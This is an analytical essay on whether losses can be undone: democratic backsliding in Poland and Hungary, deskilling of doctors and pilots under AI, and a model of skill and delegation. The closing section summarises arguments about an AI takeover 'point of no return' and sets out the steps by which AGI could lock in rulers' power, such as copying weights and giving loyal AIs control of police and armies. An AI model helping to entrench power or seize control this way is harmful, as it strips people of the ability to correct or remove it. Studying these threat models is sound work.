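The loss of weapons skills is also hard to verify in disarmament. Inspectors can weigh uranium and watch a plant being demolished, but they have no comparable way to measure what retired designers remember or to check whether they have taught anyone. A state could also maintain related skills through permitted civilian research. Negotiators may welcome the extra delay from lost expertise, but they would be unwise to rely on it instead of limits on material and regular inspections.

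## Elected governments that dismantle their checks: when can voters still undo it?

Citizens rely on elections, courts and a free press to protect them from their own government, much as a state that has disarmed relies on inspectors to notice cheating while there is still time to respond. Journalists report abuses, judges stop illegal acts, and voters can dismiss the people responsible. A society that loses these protections loses much of its ability to correct its government. An elected government can weaken all of them without a coup, and often without breaking a law.

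### Using power to keep power

*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) describes three ways elected governments dismantle the checks on their power: they appoint loyal people to courts and agencies, pass laws that weaken those checks, and sometimes break the rules. Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) used all three after winning the 2015 election. A law of January 2016 let the treasury minister hire and fire the heads of public radio and television, and dozens of journalists, editors and managers soon lost their jobs. PiS also refused to recognise judges whom the outgoing government had appointed to the Constitutional Tribunal, which can strike down laws, and replaced them with its own candidates.

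In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz won enough seats in 2010 to change the constitution without other parties' votes. The Nation's *Hungary's Rebirth* reports that Orbán redrew electoral districts to secure majorities for Fidesz, took control of the judicial system, stifled the press and put allied businessmen in charge of the economy. Each step made the next one easier, because the districts helped Fidesz win large majorities, which it could use to choose judges, who then approved its policies.

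The political scientist Paul Pierson argued that political arrangements reinforce themselves much as technical standards do, and that they are harder to reverse than arrangements in a market. A government with a majority can use its power to gain more by rewriting the rules of the next election, whereas a typewriter company could not outlaw rival keyboards. It is also hard for a new party to enter, because it needs candidates, money and publicity across the country before it can win anything, and its potential supporters have reason to wait until others have joined. Feedback is slower too, since voters judge a government every few years, on many subjects at once, while a shop learns within weeks that customers dislike a product. If a government packs a court in its first year, most people may notice only when the court decides an important case years later.

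### How often does decline turn into recovery?

The Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg scores countries' democracy from 0 to 1 each year, using the judgements of several thousand experts. Its researchers record an episode of decline when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in the first year and at least 0.10 in total.

Whether a democracy starts to decline and whether it then breaks down are separate questions. V-Dem's *U-turns*, a policy brief from January 2025, reports that 54% of democracies have had no decline since 1994. But once a decline began, democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 cases with a known outcome, or 84%. A country where democracy has broken down may still hold elections, but they no longer meet the standard for a democracy. A strong judiciary and long experience of democracy make breakdown less likely.

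According to V-Dem, 54% of the breakdowns since 1994 ended in recovery. So of 100 democracies that start to decline, about 16 avoid breakdown and 84 break down. Roughly 45 of those 84 later recover, and the other 39 have not recovered so far.

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) studied declines in all countries, including those that were never democracies. It counted a "turnaround" if a substantial improvement began within five years of the decline's end. Turnarounds followed 98 of the 204 declines that finished between 1900 and 2022 (48%), and 32 of the 46 since 1994 (70%). In 93% of turnarounds, the country roughly regained or exceeded its earlier democracy score. Recoveries took longer than declines on average. A decline lasted 2.9 years, and the country then spent 2.4 years near the bottom and 3.7 years recovering.

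The 70% figure leaves out 40 declines that were still under way in 2022. If none of those countries recovers, the rate since 1994 falls to 32 of 86, or 37%. If all of them do, it rises to 84%. Nord and colleagues suggest that about 28 of them might recover if the trend continues. That is probably optimistic, because countries that recover quickly are no longer in this group, which leaves a larger share of difficult cases.

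The five-year rule, by contrast, excludes later recoveries. Argentina's armed forces seized power in 1976 and gave it up in 1983, but the study does not count this return to democracy as a turnaround because six years separated the decline from the recovery. The study therefore measures whether countries recover soon, and some that it counts as failures later became democracies.

V-Dem also found that no democracy had regained its earlier level after a decline lasting more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia. It called reversal after that point "close to impossible". Nord and colleagues argue that people can recall the old parliament and reopen the old courts after a short coup, but a gradual takeover turns those institutions into tools of the government and weakens the groups that might oppose it. Still, a lack of recoveries is weak evidence that recovery is impossible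 when there are few cases. If 20 countries had reached the ten-year mark and none had recovered, the true chance of recovery could still be as high as about 14%.

### Do recoveries last?

Bianchi and colleagues used V-Dem's data to check whether countries whose turnarounds ended in democracy then held their scores for five years. About 82% did before 1994, but only about 10% have since then. The two countries that did so in the later period, Mali and Malawi, both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

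The two studies measured different things, though they can look contradictory side by side, as they did in *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025).

| | Nord and colleagues | Bianchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Finished declines in democracies and autocracies | Recoveries that ended in democracy |
| Recoveries well above the old level | Included (23 of 98) | Apparently left out |
| Success | The score improves substantially | The regained score holds for five years |
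| Fall that counts as a new decline | At least 0.10 | More than 0.05 |
| Result since 1994 | 70% of declines turned around | About 10% of recoveries lasted |

Several of Bianchi and colleagues' choices make recoveries look less durable. A country that slips from 0.70 to 0.64 fails their test, even though it is still well above the 0.5 they require of a democracy and V-Dem would not record a decline. V-Dem also dates the end of a recovery to the last year of clear improvement before the score stalls or falls, so some countries begin their five years at a temporary peak.

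The follow-up period matters even more. The data set ends in 2022, and Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot judge five recoveries that finished that year. Unless they used later data, though, a recovery that finished in 2020 could have failed by 2022 but could not yet have passed. The counts in their accepted manuscript also don't match its percentages. It gives 19 recoveries before 1994 and 21 after, but the percentages fit 9 successes out of 11 and 2 out of 19. Without the five recent cases, the success rate since 1994 would be about 13 or 14%, depending on which total is used.

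So the chance that a new recovery will fail is probably below 90%. These problems probably don't explain the whole fall from 82%, though, since most of them affect the earlier cases too. The types of recovery have also changed. The earlier ones include the Netherlands after the Second World War, where foreign armies had removed the occupiers. When voters remove a leader, his appointees usually stay in office and his party can run again.

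Of the 45 recoveries in the earlier example, about 5 would last at a 10% success rate and about 22 at 50%. A better estimate of this rate would help a forecaster more than a better estimate of how often countries turn around. The new autocracies may be as fragile as the recoveries. In *Democracy's Surprising Resilience*, Levitsky and Way (2023) partly attribute the survival of democracies to the difficulty of sustaining authoritarian rule. A country where neither side can consolidate power may swing back and forth for decades.

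Bianchi and colleagues blame failed recoveries partly on officials left over from the old government and partly on the winners. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 by promising to limit its powers. Loyalists of his predecessor, Mahinda Rajapaksa, still filled many institutions, and Sirisena's coalition split. In 2018 he dismissed the prime minister and tried to replace him with Rajapaksa. The attempt failed, but Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency the following year.

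### Poland after the 2023 election

PiS lost power in 2023, and Donald Tusk became prime minister. His government could quickly change whatever ministers controlled. That December, it used the state's rights as owner of the public television and radio companies to replace their managers without passing a new law.

Changes that needed legislation were much harder. President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, could veto bills, and Tusk's coalition lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override him. Parliament passed two bills to overhaul the Constitutional Tribunal, but Duda tried to stop them using his own powers and the Tribunal's authority, so the Tribunal could help block its own reform. The Tribunal had also obstructed the government's efforts to make the public media less political.

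In June 2025 Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, narrowly won the presidential election. The government had hoped for a president who would sign its reforms, but now faced the prospect of more vetoes. In October, RevDem's *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) still described the outcome for Polish democracy as uncertain.

V-Dem lists Poland as a country that avoided breakdown, while Bianchi and colleagues use it to show how hard recovery is. Both are right, because Polish voters could still remove their government, but the new government could not repair the court.

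Tusk's government also had to decide whether to obey a Tribunal whose membership it considered unlawful while it tried to restore legality. If it obeyed, PiS appointees could delay reform for years, and voters might turn against the government for failing to deliver what it promised. Ignoring the Tribunal might bring reform sooner, but a later PiS government could use the same argument against judges it disliked. A disputed measure is easier to defend if it is temporary and an independent court can review it, but in Poland the two sides disagreed about which court was independent.

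### Hungary since April 2026

On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's party Tisza defeated Fidesz after 16 years in power. It won 141 of the 199 seats and Fidesz won 52, according to ČT24's *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky*. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that the result was almost a mirror image of the previous election:

| | Winner's votes | Winner's seats | Runner-up's votes | Runner-up's seats |
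|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (Fidesz won) | 54% | 67.8% | 37% | 28% |
| 2026 (Tisza won) | 54% | 70% | 38% | 26% |

The electoral system that had enlarged Fidesz's majorities also enlarged Tisza's. Changing the constitution takes two-thirds of the seats, or 133, and Tisza would have fallen short if it had won nine fewer. Magyar would then have been in a position much like Tusk's, facing a hostile president and a constitutional court he could not change. Orbán had entrenched himself more deeply than PiS, but his system was legally easier to dismantle because it gave so much power to whoever won.

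The new parliament abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's opponents saw as a means of intimidating critics. It then passed a constitutional amendment by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz stayed away. According to PRO TV's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*, the amendment ends President Tamás Sulyok's term, restores a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges and reduces the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority. It also gives the Constitutional Court back its power to review budget laws. Four of the court's 15 judges, including its president, would have to leave, according to Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar*.

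Sulyok left office on 20 July, just over three months after the election. On 11 August parliament replaced him with András Baka, a former head of the Supreme Court (Kyiv Independent, *Hungarian parliament elects new president after ousting Orban ally*, 2026). Orbán's government had removed Baka from the court in 2011, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the removal had violated his rights.

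Money and assets have also begun to return. In May, the European Union announced that it would release about $18.4 billion it had withheld under Orbán (Los Angeles Times, *Hungary's Magyar vows accountability for Orbán era while holding firm on migration*, 2026). The government dissolved 16 foundations and says this returned assets with a book value of 1.28 trillion forints to direct state control. A new office for recovering public assets is investigating former officials, and in October police arrested György Matolcsy, the former head of the central bank, on suspicion of fraud and other abuses. Hungary joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office in August, but the office will not start work there until Hungary has its own prosecutor, which the European Commission expects next year.

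In *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, Carothers (2026) gave the government a broadly favourable verdict in September despite "occasional stumbles". Repeal is quick, but it will take longer to find out whether the courts rule against Magyar when the law requires it. Reform of the public media is also unfinished. WTOP News' *Hungary's Parliament taps András Baka as president as part of Orbán-era purge* (2026) reports that the government suspended the public broadcaster's news service, which Magyar had called a propaganda factory. The country still needs an independent replacement.

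### The dispute over Magyar's methods

Human Rights Watch said the amendment recalled the Fidesz era, when the ruling party used its constitutional majority to take over public institutions. Amnesty International said Sulyok had a right to a fair procedure. Baka, who had not yet been elected president, replied that such measures would be unacceptable in a state that respected the rule of law, but that Orbán had turned Hungary into a "captured state". In his view, Orbán's appointees were there to protect the old system after an election defeat, not to limit the government's power.

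That is a good argument for removing officials who would block every reform, but it does not justify every use of a two-thirds majority. The limits on who may stand for office are harder to defend. Parliament barred anyone who has served eight years as prime minister from holding the post again. Antena 3's *Ungaria limitează la opt ani mandatul de premier* notes that this excludes Orbán, who governed for 20 years. Tisza says the rule is not retroactive because it applies only to future appointments, including Magyar's, but its immediate effect is to prevent voters from returning Orbán as prime minister.

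Another rule bars people from running for parliament once they have served 12 years or won three elections. It applies to everyone, but it excludes long-serving politicians sooner. Several leading Fidesz politicians cannot run in 2030, while a Tisza member who first won a seat in 2026 can run in 2030 and 2034.

Other changes would limit the power of whoever governs next. Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026) reports that Tisza wants to make a constitutional majority harder to win, after Fidesz governed with one for 14 years. If Tisza does this before the next election, it will give up some of the advantage it has just inherited, which would be stronger evidence of its intentions than removing its opponents' appointees. But Tisza could first use its majority to write a new constitution and then make that constitution difficult for anyone else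 to change.

### Is a lost power to remove the government a usable threshold?

One could call the loss of democracy practically irreversible once voters can no longer remove the government at an election. Under this threshold, voters are the people who would have to act, and each election is a chance to check whether they still can. The threshold also focuses on elections because they are the most useful remaining means of correction, since a new government may be able to repair the others.

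The threshold is hard to apply in advance. If a government loses an election and leaves office, voters were able to remove it. If it wins, they may have been unable to remove it or may not have wanted to. Fidesz's victory in 2022 did not show whether Orbán would have left office if he had lost by the same margin. Four years later he lost by nearly that margin and left. Anyone who had declared in 2022 that voters could not remove him would have been wrong, even though the electoral districts and most of the media favoured him.

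A forecaster should therefore ask how large a lead in votes the opposition needs to take half the seats, and how likely it is to get that lead. If it needs two percentage points, the system is unfair but voters can still change the government, whereas if it needs 20, they very probably can't. The estimate also has to allow for biased news coverage, public money spent on the government's campaign and the chance that a defeated leader refuses to go.

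Even a correct forecast of the election would miss what happened in Poland. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an opposition has a 0.4 chance of winning and, if it wins, a 0.3 chance of getting a constitutional majority. Its chance of restoring the courts and media is 0.7 with that majority and 0.2 without it. The chance of restoration after a victory is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35, and the chance before the election is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. The forecaster therefore also has to find out which offices the old government's allies hold, when their terms end and how many votes it takes to replace them. Forecasters can find most of this in constitutions and public records years in advance.

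The winners may also keep the powers they inherit. In 2021, Zambian voters removed a government that had imprisoned Hakainde Hichilema and elected him president. He decriminalised criticism of the president, but Bianchi and colleagues report that his government later prevented opposition parties from organising. Voters therefore could not be sure of a fair chance to remove his government.

Hungary's 2030 election will be a better test than the laws its parliament has passed so far, because it will show whether opponents of Tisza can campaign and win on fair terms. If the country recovers at the average pace Nord and colleagues found, its score will stop rising in early 2030. Hungary could not pass Bianchi and colleagues' five-year test before 2035.

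## Human skills under automation: can they be relearned?

A society can lose a skill without any change in its laws or machinery. If software does a task well enough, people stop practising it. A hospital or airline whose staff can no longer work unaided will then find it hard to stop using the software. Several studies have measured how people perform without a tool they are used to, but there is less evidence on whether they improve again once the tool is gone.

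### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared how often the doctors found at least one adenoma in colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of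 lost skill.

But something other than lost skill could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that inspection time could significantly affect the detection rate.

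The results with AI add to the doubt. Trials usually find that AI raises detection, but these doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, a lower rate than before they had it. They might have done worse both with and without AI because they had become less attentive, or because they were short of time.

The Polish doctors also kept using AI on some days and worked without it on others, so the study can't show whether their detection would have recovered if the centres had removed the software.

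### What happened when doctors stopped using AI

A Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies when the trial began, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The trial counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not they were adenomas.

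| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may have been temporary and that such losses fade once doctors stop using the tool. But the trial never tested its doctors without AI during the AI period, so they may have lost some skill and regained it, or never lost any. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they hardly relied on it.

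The trial could also have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. The less experienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues is also reassuring. The study followed one centre for three years, compared over 4,700 matched colonoscopies and found no decline in detection without AI, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Some of the software's developers were on the research team. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the group without AI. The study did not assign patients at random, so this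 does not prove that AI distracted the doctors. But it is a reason for caution in using the overall detection rate to measure skill, because a doctor can raise that rate by finding more tiny growths while missing dangerous ones.

### Pilots can still fly by hand

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, switching off different aids in turn. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the steering aids off, yet the group's hand-flying was mostly intact. During the arrival phase, the pilots strayed from their assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases without those aids and 1 of 48 on autopilot, and there was no significant difference between the levels of automation.

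The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that the flight computer normally performs for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. In an interview with Inside Science, Casner compared hand-eye skills to riding a bike, which people retain once they have learned it well. Cognitive skills require a person to stop and think about the situation.

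The pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, but none practised navigating by the older radio beacons. Flying evidently does not preserve a skill that the pilot never uses in flight. The study had no earlier test of the same pilots, so it cannot show how much skill each had lost, and it did not retrain them to see how quickly they improved.

Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, then tested them before and after keeping them from flying for four months. The pilots' control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills deteriorated significantly.

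### Students who never learned the skill

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied people who were still learning, in an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, and a third with ordinary materials such as textbooks. When the students later worked without help, those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used ordinary materials. The tutoring version removed nearly all of this harm.

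PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most students with the plain chatbot just asked for the answer, and that the chatbot was right only 51% of the time. Some of the harm may therefore have come from copying wrong answers, which a more accurate chatbot would give less often. But students who copy a correct answer still get no practice in working it out.

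These students missed a chance to learn something, rather than forgetting what they had once known. They still had teachers and textbooks and could learn it later, but their exam results do not show how long that would take.

### A model of skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, used findings like these to build a mathematical model of lost skill. The three electrical engineers from South Korea conclude that people who rely on sufficiently capable AI can lose their skills abruptly and almost irreversibly. In their model, H is human skill and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Skill changes at the rate

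dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

The first term describes learning. It contains 1 − D because people learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number e represents teaching, which lets people start again from nothing. The second term describes forgetting, which increases with delegation. The numbers a and b set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

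Delegation changes at the rate

dD/dt = D(1 − D)(g(K − H) + pD)

Here K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and g sets how strongly they respond to the difference. They also copy each other, and p is the strength of this peer pressure.

When K is below 1, the equations have two stable states. In one, people have full skill and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0). In the other, they have no skill and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). The starting values of H and D determine which state people reach. When K reaches 1, the skilled state stops being stable.

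The claimed threshold of about 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 people whose skill and delegation also vary at random. This variation pushes some people into dependence before K reaches 1. Average skill stays above 0.80 while K is below 0.80, but falls to 0.59 when K is 0.85 and to 0.16 when K is 0.90.

### How long would relearning take?

Park and colleagues estimate that recovering from complete dependence takes roughly 1/(ae) time steps. With their values of a = 0.05 and e = 0.01, they say people would need about 2,000 time steps without AI to regain half their skill. They add that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

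Their own first equation gives a much shorter time. The calculation that follows is not in their paper. If delegation ends completely, D is 0 and the equation becomes dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H). Integrating it from H = 0 to H = ½ gives

t = (ln((0.5 + e)/e) + ln 2) / (a(1 + e))

With e = 0.01, this is about 4.6/a, whereas 1/(ae) is 100/a. If a = 0.05, people regain half their skill in about 92 steps, rather than the 2,000 that 1/(ae) would give.

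The longer estimate assumes that people keep learning as slowly as they do at the start. In the equation, they speed up as they learn, and by the time skill reaches 0.1 they are learning about ten times as fast. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues report a recovery time of 77.8 steps for the same e, which is close to what the equation gives if skill starts at 0.01 instead of 0.

The claim about centuries also fails with the values used in the simulations. If a step is a month and b is 0.03, ten years of complete delegation reduce full skill to about 0.03, and people need about nine years without AI to get back to 0.9. If a step is a year, they lose less in the decade but need about 23 years.

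Park and colleagues also fitted a much lower learning rate, a = 0.013, to school mathematics scores from 15 countries. If that is a rate per year, regaining half a skill from nothing would take about 350 years. But the forgetting rate they fitted to the same scores is only 0.004, so people would lose about 4% of their skill over a decade of complete delegation.

In the model, dependence lasts mainly because people go on delegating. Even if the AI's capability, K, fell to 0 and it became useless, peer pressure alone would keep everyone delegating to it, which is hard to believe of real people. Breaking the lock-in would take an outside ban on delegation that lasted until people were nearly as good as the AI. At a K of 0.9, that takes about 135 steps. If K is 1 or more, people start delegating again whenever the ban ends. The lock-in is a strong form of the hysteresis that climate scientists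 find in ocean currents, and it depends on what people choose to do, not on how fast they can learn. Under the working definition, an attempt to relearn the skill would probably succeed, but nobody is likely to make one.

### How good is the evidence for the threshold?

Park and colleagues calculated a forgetting rate for each of several fields from a single figure. For colonoscopy, they used the Polish fall of 21% over 12 weeks, which gives b = −ln(1 − 0.21)/12, or about 0.02 per week. The model would fit a fall of 5% or 60% just as well with a different b, so the fit is no evidence for the model. They also estimated how fast people forget from the Turkish students' lower scores, although those students had failed to learn something new rather than forgotten something they knew. None of these figures measures recovery, so they cannot support a claim that recovery is nearly impossible.

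The school scores are a better test because they include 102 data points. With internet use as a proxy for delegation, the model fits them well using only three fitted parameters. But scores can fall for many reasons, including the pandemic and curriculum changes, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish the cause. The scores also show no sudden collapse, and they cover no period in which people stopped using the technology.

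Park and colleagues compared real AI models with the threshold by dividing their scores by those of human experts on four tests, which cover general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. By this measure, GPT-4 had an average capability of 0.86 in March 2023, just past the threshold, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 two years later. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis and say that test scores may overstate competence at real work. They add that a less favourable estimate of GPT-4's law result would lower its average to 0.83.

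The threshold is a poor forecast because the model's time steps have no fixed length. The years since 2023 don't refute it, since a collapse could still be coming. To test it, a forecaster would have to name a skill, predict how far it will fall and by when, and measure it in people working without AI.

### Does compulsory practice help?

Park and colleagues recommend that people do a fixed share of their tasks without AI. In their simulation at a K of 0.9, average skill ends at 0.159 without such a rule and at 0.305 if people must do 20% of tasks themselves. They describe this as preserving 92% more skill, but 0.305 is still far below the starting level of about 0.8 and below the 0.5 they treat as the minimum for resilience. Only a 40% rule keeps average skill above that minimum, at 0.528.

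The first equation shows why a small share may not be enough. When skill is low and e is tiny, learning outpaces forgetting only if a(1 − D) is larger than bD. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.03, people have to do more than 37.5% of all tasks themselves. Park and colleagues assume in the simulation that AI can take over about 70% of tasks. If people do a fifth of those and the remaining 30%, they do 44% of all tasks, just above the minimum. If AI could do everything, doing a fifth of the tasks it could take over would mean doing only 20% of all tasks, which would leave people with almost no skill.

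The Polish result casts doubt on this safeguard. After AI was introduced, those doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, more than twice the recommended share, and their detection rate fell anyway. Either that much practice did not protect them, or the fall had some other cause.

Aviation rules already require pilots to practise. Casner and colleagues report that the rules allow pilots to fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but bar them from flying on instruments after six months of inactivity, because instrument flying demands more thinking. Their results suggest that such rules should name the particular skills to practise, because a pilot can spend hundreds of hours in the air while a computer does all the navigation.

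In medicine, practising without AI can harm patients. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. If doctors examined a fifth of all patients without AI, they would miss adenomas in about 1.6 more patients in every 100. Suppose this practice prevented a loss of 6 percentage points in their unaided detection, and the AI was out of order 5% of the time. The practice would then help them find adenomas during breakdowns in only 0.3 more patients in every 100, so breakdowns alone would not justify it. It might still be worthwhile if it kept doctors able to notice the AI's mistakes. Doctors could also practise on recorded examinations, where errors harm nobody, or leave the practice to those whom AI does not help, like the experienced Norwegians.

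### One person's skill or the last teacher's

All these studies tested individuals in professions and schools that still had people able to teach the skill. A doctor who has become careless, for example, can work alongside a careful colleague. The studies give little reason to think that it is usually impossible for one person to recover a skill, but they do not show what happens when a whole profession has forgotten it.

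In the model, the number e represents that difference. Park and colleagues suggest a value of 0.25 for an individual who keeps traces of an old skill and 0.01 for an institution that has lost it. They recommend keeping e above about 0.10 through training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships. The same integral shows how much the recovery time depends on e when a is 0.05:

| e | Steps to regain half the skill, without delegation | Estimate from 1/(ae) |
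|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 29 | 80 |
| 0.10 | 45 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 92 | 2,000 |
| 0.0001 | 184 | 200,000 |
| 0 | Never | Never |

Recovery time rises slowly as e shrinks and becomes infinite only at zero. For example, if every teacher can train one new teacher in two years, the number of teachers doubles every two years. A profession with eight teachers left can then have 1,024 after 14 years. With only one left, it needs 20 years, and with none it cannot recover this way. The table is probably too optimistic for small values of e, because a profession with few teachers would also learn more slowly. Halving a would double every recovery time.

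Park and colleagues assume, without direct evidence, that newcomers start with the average skill of the people already there, so if that average falls, each generation starts lower than the one before. A small study of real newcomers, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), is more encouraging. It compared six doctors in Kraków and found that those who had trained with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. But those trainees learned in a profession full of people who had practised for years without AI, and the next generation may not have such teachers.

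The successful American effort to relearn how to make the warhead material Fogbank is closer to a case where the last teachers are gone, although the laboratories still had other experts, some records and plenty of money. For a profession that now relies on AI, a forecaster could count the people who can still teach the unaided skill and find out when they expect to retire. The Polish doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, so many of them may stop working within the next 10 or 15 years.

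## Artificial intelligence: claims about a point of no return

A hospital that has lost the doctors who could work without AI could still, in principle, train new ones and stop using the software. Some writers on AI expect a more general loss, after which people could no longer steer the technology or take back the power they had given it. They often call this moment a point of no return, but they use the term for very different events, and an observer could date only some of them.

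### A deadline before the takeover

Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people planning a career in AI safety need to know when they will lose the ability to significantly reduce the risk of AI systems taking control of the world. This date comes before the one they often ask about, which is when the takeover itself might happen. A researcher whose project takes eight years to produce results will finish too late if she loses that ability in five years, even if no AI holds any power for fifteen.

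Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, gave three examples of a point of no return. A company might have a superhuman AI safely contained but not know how to align it (make it pursue the goals people intend), while competitors who don't believe in the danger are about to release their own. Less capable AIs might earn so much money across the economy that political opposition to any slowdown becomes too strong. Or persuasion software might have divided the public so badly that no government would take a warning about AI seriously.

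In each example people could still physically stop, but nobody is likely to make them. These are losses of the "will not" kind, like Germany's nuclear phase-out. Whether a loss can still be reversed also depends on who is acting. Kokotajlo defines the point of no return for people trying to reduce the risk from AI, and a government could keep the power to halt a company long after those people had lost all influence over it.

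He accepts that influence may fade over several years and that the decline may already have begun. The date of the point of no return then depends on how much remaining influence counts as significant, and later events might not settle the matter. A catastrophe would not show when it had become unavoidable, and without one, nobody could easily tell whether people had kept their influence or had never been in much danger.

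### How an institution could preserve its goals

*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines how long an imposed outcome could last. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of values exactly, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

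Human institutions change over time because their members die, successors interpret the rules differently, and rivals overthrow them. The table shows how an institution run by AGI might avoid this. Its steps follow a summary in the philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), which describes a hypothetical world power that wants to make its constitution permanent. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves.

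| Step | What the rulers do | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as its goal | Somebody knows how to give an AI a goal reliably |
| Copying | Store the AGI's weights in many places | No attack or accident reaches every store |
| Error correction | Reload the original AGI to check whether later versions still have its goals | The original can make sense of a changed world, and nobody tampers with the check |
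| Enforcement | Give loyal AIs control of the police and the armed forces | No outsider is strong enough to interfere, and nobody can build a rival AI in secret |

Copying is the safest of these steps. Suppose the rulers keep three copies, compare them regularly, and always restore the majority value. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error in a particular number between checks, the majority value for that number will be wrong in about three checks in a million. With five copies, it will be wrong in about one in a hundred million. But these figures assume that errors are independent, and a flaw in the original would be in every copy.

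Enforcement is much harder to guarantee. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, an institution with a constant risk of collapse must keep that risk below about one in 1.4 million per year. No government has lasted long enough for its record to support such an estimate, so the argument depends on AGI removing the causes that ended earlier regimes.

### From ten years in power to permanent rule

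MacAskill adds other ways present choices could shape the very distant future. Rulers might live indefinitely or design citizens who approve of them, and people might alter their own minds to make their convictions unshakeable. He does not think history's constant upheavals count against this, because a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles.

He finds "lock-in" an awkward term because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. In some of the cases that concern him most, the rulers could change society but won't. Under the distinction Bernat draws for death, their rule would be permanent but not irreversible.

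MacAskill also argues that rulers could gain permanent control by starting with temporary control and repeatedly extending it. A world government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure itself for another 20, and then for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology to make a regime permanent, and he thinks it may already be possible to pass that point.

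Whether short-term power can become permanent depends on how fast the risk of losing it falls. Suppose rulers have a 10% chance of losing power in each stage, the first stage lasts ten years, and each later stage is twice as long as the one before. They have a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years, but they are bound to lose power eventually. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves with each stage, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

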